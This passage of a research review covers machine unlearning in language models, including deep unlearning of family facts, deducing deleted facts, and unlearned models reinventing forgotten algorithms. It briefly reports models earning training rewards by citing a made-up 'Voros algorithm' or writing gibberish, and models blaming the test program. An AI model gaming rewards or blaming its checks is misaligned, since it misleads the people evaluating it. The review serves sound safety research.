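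Cui and colleagues also assume a single fixed ordering, with one set of prerequisites for each concept and no alternative clauses. In the algebra example from ALEKS, a student can reach graphing a line through either integer functions or handling expressions. If a curriculum listed integer functions as a prerequisite, a student who took the other route would get a ratio below 1 despite having no gap in their knowledge. A model's violations may likewise mean that it reached the item by another route, or they may reflect memorisation, as Cui and colleagues suspect, and the ratio cannot distinguish the two.

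Most of the models tested were much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes on third-grade mathematics, which would push their ratios towards 1 whether or not their knowledge follows the human order. Researchers would need much harder questions to learn anything about newer models with this measure.

### Do models have an order of their own?

Models might share an order of their own even if they don't follow the human one. If so, a stronger model should correctly answer nearly every question that a weaker one does. Cui and colleagues took the questions the weaker learner got right and measured how many the stronger learner also got right. They rescaled the result so that 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 means the stronger learner got them all right.

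Student groups of low, middle and high ability had overlap scores close to 1, while the score between GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was only 0.38. GPT-4.1-mini correctly answered about 91 percent of the questions that Claude got right, compared with the 85 percent expected by chance. The open models overlapped more with one another, perhaps because they share training data. Here too the comparison favours the students, because averaging over thousands of them hides individual gaps and mistakes, while each model's errors count in full.

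The evidence is better that models learn skills in a similar order to one another. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested models from four families at regular points during training. It used 53 simple tasks, such as turning "write" into "writing", and 38 tasks that chain simple ones together, such as turning "write" into "WRITING". The models reached 80 percent accuracy on the tasks in similar orders, with an average correlation of 0.81 between models, where 1 would mean identical orders. The orders were much less similar when the threshold was a share of each model's own best score.

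In 54 of 76 cases, models passed the test for a combined task no earlier than the tests for its parts. In the other 22, a model passed the combined test before it had passed the test for at least one part, even though the researchers had built the combined tasks out of the parts. Either the model learned the combination without using the part as a separate skill, or it had the skill and failed the test for some other reason. If models can fail a test despite having the skill, some of the violations that Cui and colleagues counted may not be real gaps.

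Even if models share an order of difficulty, it may differ from the human one. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave exam questions to 21 models and compared how difficult each question was for the models and for students. The correlation was 0.39 on SAT mathematics and only 0.13 on a medical licensing exam. Of the mathematics questions in the hardest third for students, 32 percent were answered correctly by over 90 percent of the models. The reverse was rare, and in each subject most models got the same question wrong for at most 1.3 percent of the questions in the easiest third for students. Individual models miss easy questions, but they tend to miss different ones, so these studies give little evidence that models in general lack particular elementary topics.

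A model can also contain information about the human order without following it. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports that a linear formula can predict human difficulty ratings from a model's internal activations, even though models solve hard problems and often fail easier ones.

### Consequences for removal

A developer might try to remove an advanced skill by deleting something people must learn first, but the skill may survive if models don't depend on the human prerequisites. Qwen3-Next-80B got at least one listed prerequisite wrong for just over half of the questions it answered correctly, so it evidently didn't need the complete set. But it got at least 80 percent of the prerequisites right in about 85 percent of those cases, and missing one question in sixteen is a much smaller gap than losing a whole concept.

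More generally, a skill may survive the deletion of a prerequisite because learners need prerequisites to acquire a skill but may not need them afterwards. Many adults who learned multiplication as repeated addition now just remember the products. A trained model has already acquired its skills, so deleting a prerequisite may come too late. Data filtering is different because it withholds the material while the model is still learning, though the model may still acquire the skill through a different set of prerequisites.

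In the opposite case, the developer deletes the advanced skill and leaves its prerequisites. The theory implies only that a learner in this position is ready to relearn the skill, and Cui and colleagues found some evidence that reminding models of prerequisites helps them little. They put three worked examples in the prompt before each question and compared different kinds of example. Examples of prerequisites changed the accuracy of three Qwen models by −0.56, +0.70 and +0.50 percentage points. Examples on the same concept, or with similar wording, generally helped more, and random examples often helped as much as prerequisites did. A worked example on the same concept comes close to resupplying the skill, because it shows the model how to use it.

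But this is weak evidence against recomposition. Nothing had been removed from the models, and they could already answer most of the questions and most of the prerequisites, so the examples mainly reminded them of things they knew. A direct test would delete one concept from a model, confirm that it was gone, and then check whether the model could still use the concepts that build on it and whether it could work out the deleted concept again from its prerequisites.

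Until researchers run such tests, a curriculum can suggest which deletions to try, but researchers will need to measure their effects on the model itself. If models' knowledge overlaps as little as Cui and colleagues found, a deletion that works on one model may not work on another.

### Diagnosing what unlearning leaves behind

Lang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Value Metrics*, developed UNCD to take such measurements after unlearning. It borrows from cognitive diagnosis, a branch of educational testing that estimates a student's mastery of each concept from answers to many questions. UNCD treats each version of a model, before, during and after unlearning, as a student. A statistical model then estimates that student's mastery of every concept from its right and wrong answers and a table of the concepts each question requires.

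Lang and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to two models to remove knowledge useful for cyberattacks. The average mastery estimate correlated strongly with the ordinary test score (0.93), but the estimates for individual concepts showed differences that the score did not. One method lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 62 to 17 percent, yet the model still seemed proficient in some areas. Two other methods left it with nearly equal scores, 56 and 57 percent, but weakened its mastery of different concepts.

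A low total score can thus be a poor guide to how much knowledge remains, particularly if the questions combine several concepts. Someone who forgets only how to carry a digit will get most long additions wrong but has just one thing to relearn. The total also does not measure damage to other subjects. The method that brought the score down to 17 percent also cut the model's accuracy on ordinary computer science from 57 to 30 percent, while its general knowledge fell only from 62 to 60 percent. The harm was greatest in the subject closest to the target, as one would expect if knowledge within a field is interconnected.

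UNCD estimates the model's knowledge state but has no map of prerequisites or clauses. A developer can use it to find which concepts remain and target them in another round of unlearning, as Lang and colleagues did with some success. UNCD does not show whether the remaining concepts are enough to rebuild the missing ones.

### Recommending the next lesson

A model that has lost a capability might still help a person acquire it by teaching the prerequisites. To tutor well, it has to identify which items the learner is ready for. This requires knowledge of the order of prerequisites, whether or not the model's own capabilities follow that order.

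Models can name prerequisites reasonably well. Le and Abel (2025), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Prerequisite Skills?*, asked 13 models for the prerequisites of 3,196 job skills and compared the answers with lists from a European skills classification. The best model scored 0.83 out of 1 on a measure that credits related wording as well as exact matches.

Steiner and Hochweber set a stricter test. They used four small topics on linear functions from Swiss secondary schools, with 23 tasks and 50 possible knowledge states in all. For each state, they asked six models to name every task the student was ready to learn next and no others, which amounts to finding the outer fringe. The models included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are newer than the models Cui and colleagues tested.

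Given only descriptions of the tasks, the models named exactly the right set 61.3 percent of the time. Asking them to work out the prerequisites first barely changed the figure, to 62.8 percent, but it rose to 96.3 percent when Steiner and Hochweber supplied the prerequisites. The models could therefore apply an ordering but often could not reconstruct the one the school used. On slope, they were right only 36 percent of the time from descriptions alone, compared with 98.5 percent with the prerequisites.

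Some of the answers counted as failures may be defensible advice, because the reference answers allow only one set of prerequisites per task. Steiner and Hochweber acknowledge that allowing alternative combinations would need a richer structure. Most failures were partial. From descriptions alone, the models found 88 percent of the suitable tasks on average, and 80 percent of the tasks they recommended were suitable. A student who followed this advice would sometimes start a task too early, but would usually have a suitable one to work on.

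A model that is weak at ordering lessons can therefore probably still be a useful tutor. If a textbook or course outline gives the order, the learner can supply it, and Steiner and Hochweber note that a simple program can then compute the next steps without a language model. They did not test whether the recommendations helped anyone learn.

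## Family relationships: deducing a deleted fact from the facts left behind

Researchers can write down every connection in a family tree, whereas nobody has a complete map of which mathematical skills support which in a language model. With the full tree, they can calculate what a developer would have to delete so that a given fact could not be deduced from the rest. Wu and colleagues did this for a set of invented people, then measured how close four unlearning methods came to making the necessary deletions.

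In their example, the fact to remove is "Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross". The model also knows two other facts:

- A: Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross.
- B: Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross.

If the developer removes only the target, anyone who can get A and B out of the model can work it out again.

### What has to go along with a fact

Wu and colleagues write a fact as two people joined by a relation, such as (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross). They write a rule as a pattern that holds for any people X, Y and Z:

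(X, husband, Z) and (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y)

In words, if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then Y is X's child. Let K be all the facts the model knows and R all the rules. The deductive closure of K, written Ω(K, R), consists of K and everything that follows from it by applying the rules repeatedly. It is like Taşkesen's closure, except that no step needs a lesson.

Now suppose an unlearning method removes a set of facts U in order to get rid of the target k. The facts that remain are K \ U. Unlearning is deep if

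k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

which means that the target does not follow from the remaining facts. It is superficial if the model no longer has the target itself but the target is still in the closure. A developer who wants to keep both A and B and lose only their consequence is therefore asking for superficial unlearning.

A deletion set is minimal if it achieves deep unlearning and no smaller part of it would. The example has two such sets, {target, A} and {target, B}, because the deduction needs both A and B. Suppose the model also knows that Wyatt has a sister, Ada, and that Ada's mother is Camila. These two facts give a second way to deduce the target, so the developer must also delete one of them. Each deduction can be blocked in two ways, so there are now four minimal sets of three facts each.

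The sets can grow much larger, because a deleted fact may follow from others. Even after A is deleted, it can still be deduced if the model retains the fact that Wyatt has a brother whose father is Xavier. Wu and colleagues report that deeply unlearning one fact in their data can require removing more than ten.

Wu and colleagues wrote a program to find minimal sets of facts to delete so that a target fact can no longer be deduced. The program searches for every combination of facts that yields the target and deletes one fact at random from each combination that is still intact. It then repeats this process for each deleted fact. Finally, it restores any fact that doesn't make the original target deducible again. They ran the program many times with different random choices, and for more than half of the facts it found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets.

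There can be several routes to a fact, and each is much like a clause in knowledge space theory. But a clause also contains everything that its own members require, whereas a rule gives only the last step of a deduction. A student who has mastered an item must also have mastered at least one of its clauses, but a model can name Camila's child even if Xavier never appeared in its training data. The developer therefore has to delete the target fact as well as the supporting facts.

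### Four methods on invented families

Wu and colleagues used invented people because public databases have gaps and because it is hard to establish which real facts a model knows. One database they looked at sometimes listed country A as a neighbour of country B but not B as a neighbour of A. Their data cover 100 fictitious people in four generations, with 400 facts about family relationships and 300 about birth years, birthplaces and jobs. The family facts are connected by 48 rules.

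Wu and colleagues trained four models on these facts until the models had memorised them. The models were GPT2-XL and Phi-1.5, which have at most about 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and Llama2-7b and Llama3-8b, which have 7 and 8 billion. They then chose 55 target facts, five for each of 11 family relations, and removed each one separately.

They compared gradient ascent with three other unlearning methods. Negative preference optimization, like gradient ascent, makes the target less probable, but it limits how far the model can drift from its original state. The other two methods first overtrain a copy of the model on the target. The task vector method then moves the original model's parameters in the opposite direction from the copy's change. Who's Harry Potter, named after an earlier attempt to make a model forget the novels, leaves the original's parameters unchanged and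 lowers the probability of the words that overtraining made more likely.

Wu and colleagues measure success by recall and accuracy. Recall is the deleted share of whichever minimal set the method came closest to deleting in full. Accuracy is the share of all other facts that the model still has. Each method has an adjustable strength, and increasing it tends to raise recall and lower accuracy.

No method reached an average of 80 percent on both measures across the 55 targets. The table gives the share of other facts each model kept when the method was strong enough to reach at least 80 percent recall.

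| Model | Gradient ascent | Negative preference optimization | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 66% | 53% | 56% | 13% |
| Phi-1.5 | 62% | 41% | 56% | 21% |
| Llama2-7b | 77% | 69% | 64% | 7% |
| Llama3-8b | 72% | 74% | 63% | 19% |

Even in the best result, 77 percent, the model lost about 160 of some 700 facts in the process of removing one. The figures for Who's Harry Potter are so low mainly because its recall leveled off well below 80 percent, no matter how high the setting.

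A recall of 80 percent is also a lenient standard. If a method has deleted enough facts that the target can no longer be deduced, the deleted facts include a complete minimal set, and recall is 100 percent. If recall is lower, the target can still be deduced from the remaining facts, unless the program missed the relevant set. The threshold therefore measures progress towards deep unlearning, and a method could pass it without deeply unlearning any fact.

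However, the methods had a hard task, because Wu and colleagues gave them only the target fact and not the facts that support it, which were deleted only as a side effect. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little other damage, but other facts were lost when Wu and colleagues increased its strength until the supporting facts were removed too. The damage was greatest close to the target. At a recall of 80 percent, the two Llama models kept over 80 percent of the biographical facts but only about 60 percent of the family facts. The experiment shows that deleting a fact does not automatically delete the right supporting facts, but it does not show how well a method would do if given a list of them.

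Three of the methods were more accurate on the two larger models, typically by about 10 percentage points. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models better capture how facts are related, so unlearning spreads to the relevant facts. The four models also differ in age and training data, so this is only one possible explanation. All four were small even by 2024 standards, and GPT2-XL dates from 2019.

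### Real facts and ordinary text

Outside an invented family, people often infer facts from clues that don't prove them. Someone who hears who signs a company's executive decisions can make a good guess at who runs it. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced the fixed rules with a judge, OpenAI's o4-mini. For each of two other models, they chose 200 facts that the model had learned and that appear in YAGO3-10, a large database built mostly from Wikipedia and Wikidata. They applied several unlearning methods, then asked the model about related facts, looking for chains of up to three steps, and recorded its confidence in each fact. The judge was given only these related facts and confidence levels, and rated from 0 to 5 how well it could infer the deleted fact.

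In one case, a model had apparently lost the fact that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. It retained the facts that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. The deleted fact doesn't follow logically from these two, but the judge guessed it correctly.

Wei and colleagues measured effectiveness on a scale from 0, where unlearning had no effect, to 1, where the target can no longer be inferred. In most tests, the score was at least 20 percent lower when they took related facts into account than when they tested the target alone. Some of the larger percentages mean little because the method had hardly removed anything. A fall from 0.027 to 0.007, for example, counts as 74 percent. The result for negative preference optimization on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model is more informative. The score fell from 0.690 to 0.585,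 while 94 percent of the answers about neighbouring facts stayed the same. This is a fairly good compromise between forgetting and damage, but on the other model, Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure scored only 0.055 on the target alone and 0.004 with related facts.

Facts that a model holds with low confidence can also help someone deduce a deleted fact. When Wei and colleagues raised the confidence threshold for counting a fact, unlearning looked more effective because the judge had fewer clues. A developer who checks only high-confidence facts may therefore overlook some of the evidence.

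The judge makes mistakes. Its ratings of 50 targets correlated strongly with those of three PhD students, but it sometimes failed to follow an inference through several steps, and the students overlooked some routes when there were 50 to 100 related facts to consider. Both kinds of mistake make unlearning look more effective than it is.

Before researchers attribute a deleted fact's return to deduction, they have to check whether the model ever lost it. In *Erasing Without Remembering*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested 15 unlearning methods on questions closely related to the deleted fact. An earlier version of the study (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) illustrates these questions with the fact that Prince William is the son of Prince Charles. One question rewords the original, another calls Charles by his full name, a third asks who William's father is, and the last asks for the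 birthday of Prince Charles's son.

Models that had unlearned a fact could still recall reworded answers, and their middle layers still held the fact even when the output did not. The birthday question is particularly useful because it involves reasoning from the deleted fact to another fact, whereas Wu and colleagues' example involves reasoning from other facts to the deleted one. A correct answer therefore suggests that the model still has the deleted fact, although it could also have learned the birthday as a fact about "Charles's son".

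*Erasing Without Remembering* also introduces PERMU, a method that scrambles the model's representation of the words that identify the subject. It then trains the model to give low probability to every answer that depended on those words, including reworded answers. PERMU improved the forgetting of related questions by up to 40.73 percent in models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. The method addresses hidden knowledge more directly than it addresses deduction.

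The wording of the training text also affects how easily a fact can be removed. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) used the invented families again, counting 862 facts rather than 700, along with a set of invented authors. They trained models on the same facts in different wordings, then applied gradient ascent and the task vector method. Unlearning was harder when the training text had expressed the facts to be removed in three different ways. It was easier when the text had expressed the facts to be kept, or all the facts, in several ways. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri think varied wording may lead a model to store facts in a more orderly way, making individual facts easier to remove.

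Mixing facts together had the largest effect. In one version of the training text, a single paragraph gave Richard Perry's birth year, job, wife and children. When the researchers tried to remove one of these facts and keep the rest, unlearning was almost completely ineffective in all but one setting. The models lost wanted and unwanted facts at about the same rate. Removing everything in a paragraph worked better, and so did removing one fact from a paragraph that gave each fact its own sentence.

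Most real text mixes facts in this way. In the original family experiment, Wu and colleagues trained the models on a separate question and answer for each fact, so removing a fact from a model trained on ordinary biographies may be harder than their results suggest. But the same effect could help with deep unlearning. A biography often contains both a fact and the facts that support it, so removing the whole passage may break some of the routes for deducing the fact at once, though everything else in the passage would be lost too. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri did not test this. They also worked with models that had learned the facts in a short final round of training, and unlearning may work differently on knowledge from a model's main training.

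### Cutting the known routes

If a developer can find the facts that support a target, a better approach is to choose which of them to delete. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, September 2026) describes a method for doing this. It first searches for chains of facts that lead from the target's subject to its object, such as from Ron Weasley to Ginny. To find these chains, it prompts the model for facts about each person and searches the model's internal activations for names missing from its answers. A second model then checks whether each chain supports the target.

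The last step is a minimum cut, a standard calculation on networks. It weights each fact by the model's confidence in it, then finds the set with the lowest total weight whose deletion would break every chain in the search results. It therefore tends to select facts in which the model has less confidence. In Wu and colleagues' terms, this is one of many possible deletion sets, and it is only guaranteed to break the chains that the search found.

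Wang, Niu and colleagues tested this on two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, which are much larger and newer than those in the original study. For each model, they selected the 100 Harry Potter facts with the most supporting routes. The table shows the results for negative preference optimization combined with ordinary training on facts the model should keep. A broken-route score of 1, the maximum, means that every known route to the targets includes at least one fact the model no longer has.

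| Model | Facts to delete | Score for broken routes | Neighbouring answers unchanged | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 0.555 | 94.8% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.947 | 61.3% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and minimum cut | 0.883 | 89.1% | 88.6% |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets only | 0.387 | 92.6% | 77.8% |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.999 | 19.6% | 66.2% |
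| Gemma4-31B | Targets and minimum cut | 0.583 | 84.4% | 74.4% |

(Before unlearning, the models scored 90.0 and 81.4 percent on the reasoning test.)

On Qwen, the minimum cut gave most of the benefit of deleting every supporting fact and did much less damage. The cut helped other unlearning methods less. With plain gradient ascent, for example, the score rose from 0.799 to 0.926, but the share of neighbouring answers that stayed the same fell from 88.5 to 74.5 percent. On Gemma, the cut left many routes usable with every method, with scores from 0.491 to 0.700. With gradient ascent and training on facts to keep, Gemma's score on the reasoning test was also lower, at 59.0 percent compared with 74.4 percent after deletion of the targets alone.

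Deleting only the targets breaks so many routes probably in part because the targets are well-connected facts from one fictional world, so many of them support one another. A developer removing a single fact would not have this advantage.

The weaker results on Gemma may be due to the search. It found 1,376 valid routes, about half of the 2,794 that Wang, Niu and colleagues had assembled from the books as a reference. On Qwen it found 2,618, compared with 3,197 in the reference set. Without reading the internal activations, the search found only 828 valid routes on Gemma. But a developer can cut only the routes they know about, even in a set of novels that researchers can search from beginning to end.

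The method also became less effective as the list of targets grew. On Qwen the average score was 0.991 for 50 targets, 0.915 for 100 and 0.729 for 200. Wang, Niu and colleagues suggest that the search covered the additional targets less well. A developer might want to remove many more than 200 facts about a technical field.

*GONE* (2026) describes a method that instead aims to isolate the target fact and protect related ones. It reports less leakage through reasoning than earlier methods and better preservation of the surrounding knowledge. Preventing leakage and preserving related facts may be compatible for a model's own answers, because a model can have two facts that together imply the target and still fail to connect them. The goals conflict if both facts are protected and an outsider can get them out of the model, because the outsider can then deduce the target.

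### From family facts to practical skills

In the family experiment, a fact is deeply unlearned when it can't be deduced from the remaining facts using the 48 rules. These rules only connect family relationships, but the data contain other clues. Children in the invented families take their father's surname and were usually born in the same state as a parent. Suppose a developer deletes the target fact, that Camila is Wyatt Ross's mother, and the fact that his father is Xavier Ross. The rules can no longer be used to deduce who Wyatt's mother is. But someone who learns that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross could easily guess from the surname that Wyatt is their son.

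The rules themselves are not always reliable. A woman's husband may have a child from an earlier relationship, so the rule about Camila would sometimes give a wrong answer. As printed, two of Wu and colleagues' ten rules for the relation "child" would count a son-in-law as a son and a daughter-in-law as a daughter. This may be only a misprint, but it shows that rules are easy to get wrong even for a subject everyone understands.

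No comparable rule book exists for a practical skill such as repairing an engine or growing a crystal. It would have to cover the facts involved, the substitutes for each, the shortcuts, and whatever a practitioner could learn by trial and error. The supporting knowledge is also likely to be more general than the name of Camila's husband, so deleting it would likely do more harm to the model's other abilities.

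These differences make a skill harder to block than a fact, but also harder to rebuild. A family deduction takes one or two steps and is either right or wrong, while a skill may need a long series of steps. If someone gets each of 20 independent steps right 90 percent of the time, the whole series succeeds about 12 percent of the time. Someone who can see where an attempt went wrong and try again will do better, so much depends on how quickly and clearly mistakes show up. Partial success may also be enough, as when a badly repaired engine still runs.

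Neither Wu and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues asked the unlearned models to deduce the deleted facts themselves. A model may hold every premise and still not draw the conclusion, especially if it has to reason without writing out the steps. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) found that the training data needed for this kind of unwritten reasoning grows exponentially with the number of steps. A model's failure to draw the conclusion does little to protect a family fact, because anyone who has the premises can deduce it in a few seconds. With a practical skill, combining the parts may be most of the work, and a person who can't do it would need a model that can.

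## Twenty algorithms: reinventing what a model was made to forget

Zhao and colleagues asked unlearned models to rebuild textbook algorithms they had lost, a test that the researchers who deleted family facts did not run. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a type of problem, such as finding the shortest route on a map. They took three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, made each forget one of 20 algorithms at a time, and then gave it a problem that called for the missing algorithm. For 11 of the 20, at least one model rebuilt the algorithm without hints.

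Reinventing an algorithm is more like rebuilding a practical skill than deducing a family fact is. An algorithm rarely follows from a few premises in one or two steps, so a model has to try ideas until something works. Algorithms are also harmless to study, and a computer can test the result within seconds.

### Making a model forget an algorithm

The unlearning has two stages. In the first, the model trains on examples in which it fails to recognise the algorithm. Zhao and colleagues made these by replacing the algorithm's name in a question with a random string, recording the model's confused answer and putting the real name back. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Another model judges each answer and rewards it only if it reveals nothing about the algorithm, contains no made-up algorithm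 names and is readable. In early trials without the last two conditions, some models earned the reward by attributing the solution to a non-existent "Voros algorithm", and others by writing gibberish.

Some of the training questions name the algorithm and ask how it works. Others describe a problem and ask how to solve it, so that the problem alone will not prompt the model to recall the algorithm. The model also trains on ordinary mathematics and programming tasks to preserve its other abilities. The researchers remove only one algorithm at a time, so the model retains closely related algorithms.

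### The problems, the hints and the feedback

Each task describes a problem and sets limits on time and memory that the forgotten algorithm can meet. The wording varies, and one version of the shortest-route problem is about altars connected by "leylines". The model writes a Python program, which it can test before submitting.

The time limit is essential because a model can often solve the problem with a slower method it still has. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest routes from one point to all others. It repeatedly takes the point nearest the start that it has not yet dealt with and checks whether going through that point shortens the route to any of its neighbours. For N points and M links, the number of steps grows roughly as N² + M. The Bellman–Ford algorithm also finds the shortest routes, but it goes through all the links repeatedly, taking up to about N × M steps. With 1,000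 points and links in both directions between every pair, Dijkstra's algorithm needs about 2 million steps and Bellman–Ford up to a billion.

Zhao and colleagues gave the models three levels of help. At the lowest level, a model gets only the task. At the next, it also gets the main idea, which for Dijkstra's algorithm is to choose the closest unvisited point at each step and use it to update its neighbours. At the highest, it gets the whole procedure step by step and only has to turn it into a program.

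Even the task without hints reveals that a fast enough algorithm exists, because it specifies the required speed. The original inventors did not know this, but someone trying to rebuild a removed capability usually would, so the test is realistic in this respect.

When a submission fails, the unlearned model receives the program it wrote and the error, and must explain what went wrong without giving a solution. It then tries again with this explanation. Because the same model writes the feedback, the test result is the only outside information in it.

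An attempt counts as a recovery if the model submits a program that passes every test within the limits. Zhao and colleagues added a manual review to this automatic scoring. In an earlier version of the study, which used ten algorithms, they ran 128 attempts per algorithm at each hint level. A model that fails all 128 could still have a true success rate of up to about 2 percent.

### Hints as a measure of distance

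Without hints, the two models trained to reason at length before answering recovered the missing algorithm in 30 and 35 percent of attempts. Both failed every attempt on nine of the 20 algorithms, so they succeeded about 55 and 64 percent of the time on the other 11. With step-by-step hints, both averaged about 73 percent over all 20.

At least one model recovered 11 of the 12 easier algorithms without hints, and none recovered any of the eight harder ones.

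The hint levels roughly measure how far an algorithm is from what the model still knows. In knowledge space theory, this distance is the number of lessons a learner needs, and hints let researchers test how much of a lesson a model can do without. The table shows the share of successful attempts for one reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, in the earlier version of the study.

| Algorithm | What it does | No hint | Main idea | Step by step |
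|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclid's | Finds the largest number that divides two others | 64.8% | 97.7% | 100% |
| Dijkstra's | Finds the shortest routes from one point | 22.7% | 83.6% | 98.4% |
| Majority vote | Finds the item that makes up over half of a list | 0% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Prim's | Finds the cheapest network joining all points | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Knuth–Morris–Pratt | Finds a word in a long text | 0% | 10.2% | 18.0% |
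| Strassen's | Multiplies large tables of numbers | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The majority vote algorithm seems to depend on the single idea that a program can find the majority item while storing only one candidate and one count. The count goes up when the next item matches the candidate and down when it does not. The model never came up with this idea unaided, but it nearly always reinvented the algorithm once it was given the idea.

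Strassen's algorithm multiplies two matrices, which are square tables of numbers, by cutting each into quarters. The obvious method then needs eight multiplications of quarters, but Strassen's needs seven. The main-idea hint gives the goal of using fewer than eight, but not the method. The step-by-step hint lists all seven products and how to combine them, and the model still failed every time. In the revised study, Qwen3-4B-Thinking also failed on this problem without hints before any unlearning, so its failure afterwards doesn't show whether a removed algorithm can be rebuilt.

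In the earlier version, Zhao and colleagues trained the model further on the Strassen problem itself, with the step-by-step hint, and rewarded correct programs that ran quickly. The model then produced correct programs for five of the eight versions of the problem. It had probably lacked the ability to carry out a long series of steps accurately, which improved with practice.

How hard an algorithm is to reinvent also depends on the model. Prim's algorithm works much like Dijkstra's, since both keep adding the nearest remaining point, though they measure nearness differently. Qwen3-4B-Thinking recovered Dijkstra's in 22.7 percent of unaided attempts and Prim's in none. Ministral, a 14-billion-parameter model in the earlier version, recovered Prim's in 19.5 percent and Dijkstra's in 1.6 percent. A developer therefore can't assume that if one model fails to reinvent an algorithm, another will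 too.

A model that scores zero may still be able to solve the problem. In a follow-up experiment on Prim's algorithm, with the main idea given as a hint, and on Knuth–Morris–Pratt, without hints, the model already had correct programs for every version of the problem, but they were too slow to count as successes. It had lost only the efficient method. Whether this matters for a dangerous capability would depend on how much worse the remaining method is. A program that takes an hour instead of a minute may be good enough for someone who needs only one answer.

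### What feedback adds

Feedback helped in one attempt to recover Dijkstra's algorithm but not in another. In the successful attempt, the model first submitted a program that treated every link as the same length. It then tried Bellman–Ford, which ran out of time, and the feedback explained why that method was too slow. In the fourth round, it submitted a program that scanned the unprocessed points for the nearest one, and the program passed.

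In the unsuccessful attempt, the model also received feedback that Bellman–Ford was too slow, but it was still submitting that algorithm in the twentieth round. By then it had begun to suggest that the time limit might be a mistake.

Feedback raised the success rate but led to the recovery of only one more algorithm. In the earlier version, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average without hints rose from 9.5 percent with no feedback to 21.8 percent with its own feedback, and it recovered the same five algorithms in both cases. With feedback from DeepSeek-V3.2, a much stronger model that had not been made to forget anything, the average was 34.8 percent. The additional algorithm was Prim's, recovered in 1.6 percent of attempts, but a reviewer that knows the answer may reveal some of it even when told not to.

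One reason for the improvement is that feedback kept the model working on the problem. Without it, the answers became shorter from round to round and contained fewer new ideas, and in some cases the model gave up or blamed the testing program. Zhao and colleagues call this "thought collapse". Feedback seems to help a model finish an idea it can already reach, by correcting mistakes and ruling out dead ends, but it helps less when the model never comes up with the central idea.

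### Remembered, reinvented or damaged?

To check that a model had forgotten an algorithm, Zhao and colleagues asked it about 50 questions on the subject and had a judge read both its reasoning and its answers. In the earlier version of the study, Qwen3-4B-Thinking showed no knowledge of the removed algorithm in 99.8 percent of cases on average. But such questions can miss hidden knowledge. In the revised study, forgetting was least complete for Dijkstra's algorithm, so the most vivid example of reinvention is also one of the less certain ones.

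The researchers also trained a copy of the unlearned model to imitate it, which earlier research had found makes unlearning more robust. The copy recovered the same five algorithms. This is consistent with reinvention but doesn't rule out memory, because the copy may have picked up traces of the knowledge from the model it imitated.

Zhao and colleagues also tested blocking only an algorithm's name, including on models with 27 and 31 billion parameters. This lowered recovery even though it did not delete the algorithm. The name probably helps a model retrieve the procedure, since training texts often give the two together. Some of the drop after unlearning may therefore come from losing the name. An unlearned model that succeeds may also be recalling a procedure it can no longer name.

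Damage from unlearning can make reinvention look harder than it is. Most of the damage Zhao and colleagues measured was modest. In the earlier version of the study, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average score fell from 55.2 to 50.3 percent on a programming test and from 81.3 to 77.0 percent on a mathematics competition. But some removals in the revised version did much more harm. Removing the Hungarian method, which assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost, sharply reduced the mathematics score of Gemma, another of the models, as did removing the inverse Burrows–Wheeler transform, which restores a text after a rearrangement used in data compression. If a model has lost much of its general mathematical ability, its failure to reinvent the Hungarian method is only weak evidence of how hard the method is to rebuild.

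The unlearning may also have discouraged reinvention directly. The judge withheld the reward from any answer that contained the algorithm's procedure, whether the model had remembered it or worked it out. In one case, a model failed to name Dijkstra's algorithm but pieced together its main steps, and the judge counted this as a failure to forget. For Dijkstra's algorithm, the judge's instructions in the earlier version also penalised any suggestion that Prim's algorithm or a priority queue could be used for shortest paths. A priority queue is a list from which a program can always take the smallest item, and is a standard way to find the nearest remaining point.

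In the unsuccessful attempt described above, the model considered a priority queue, which was the right idea, but dismissed it with the words "But that's for Prim's algorithm". Training may have taught it to reject the idea, although one remark is not proof. If so, the model learned not to combine two pieces of knowledge that it still has, and a person reading its answer could get past this obstacle by seeing the connection.

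The results with hints help show how serious the damage was. A model that could no longer program would fail even when given the full procedure, but the two reasoning models succeeded about 73 percent of the time. General damage is therefore unlikely to explain most of their unaided failures. The results are weaker evidence that the models could still search for new ideas, since following instructions requires much less of that ability. In the other 27 percent of attempts, the models failed even with the procedure, so their unaided failures on those algorithms may have had nothing to do with invention.

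The step-by-step hints restore most of what the researchers removed, so the success rate with them does not measure reinvention. The main-idea hints restore part of it, and how much varies. The hint for Dijkstra's algorithm contains nearly the whole method, whereas the one for Strassen's leaves out the difficult part. Only the unaided attempts test whether the models can rebuild an algorithm from the knowledge that remains, and even for those, Zhao and colleagues' approximate upper bound is valid only if unlearning did not hinder the models.

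### A new algorithm for 3-SAT

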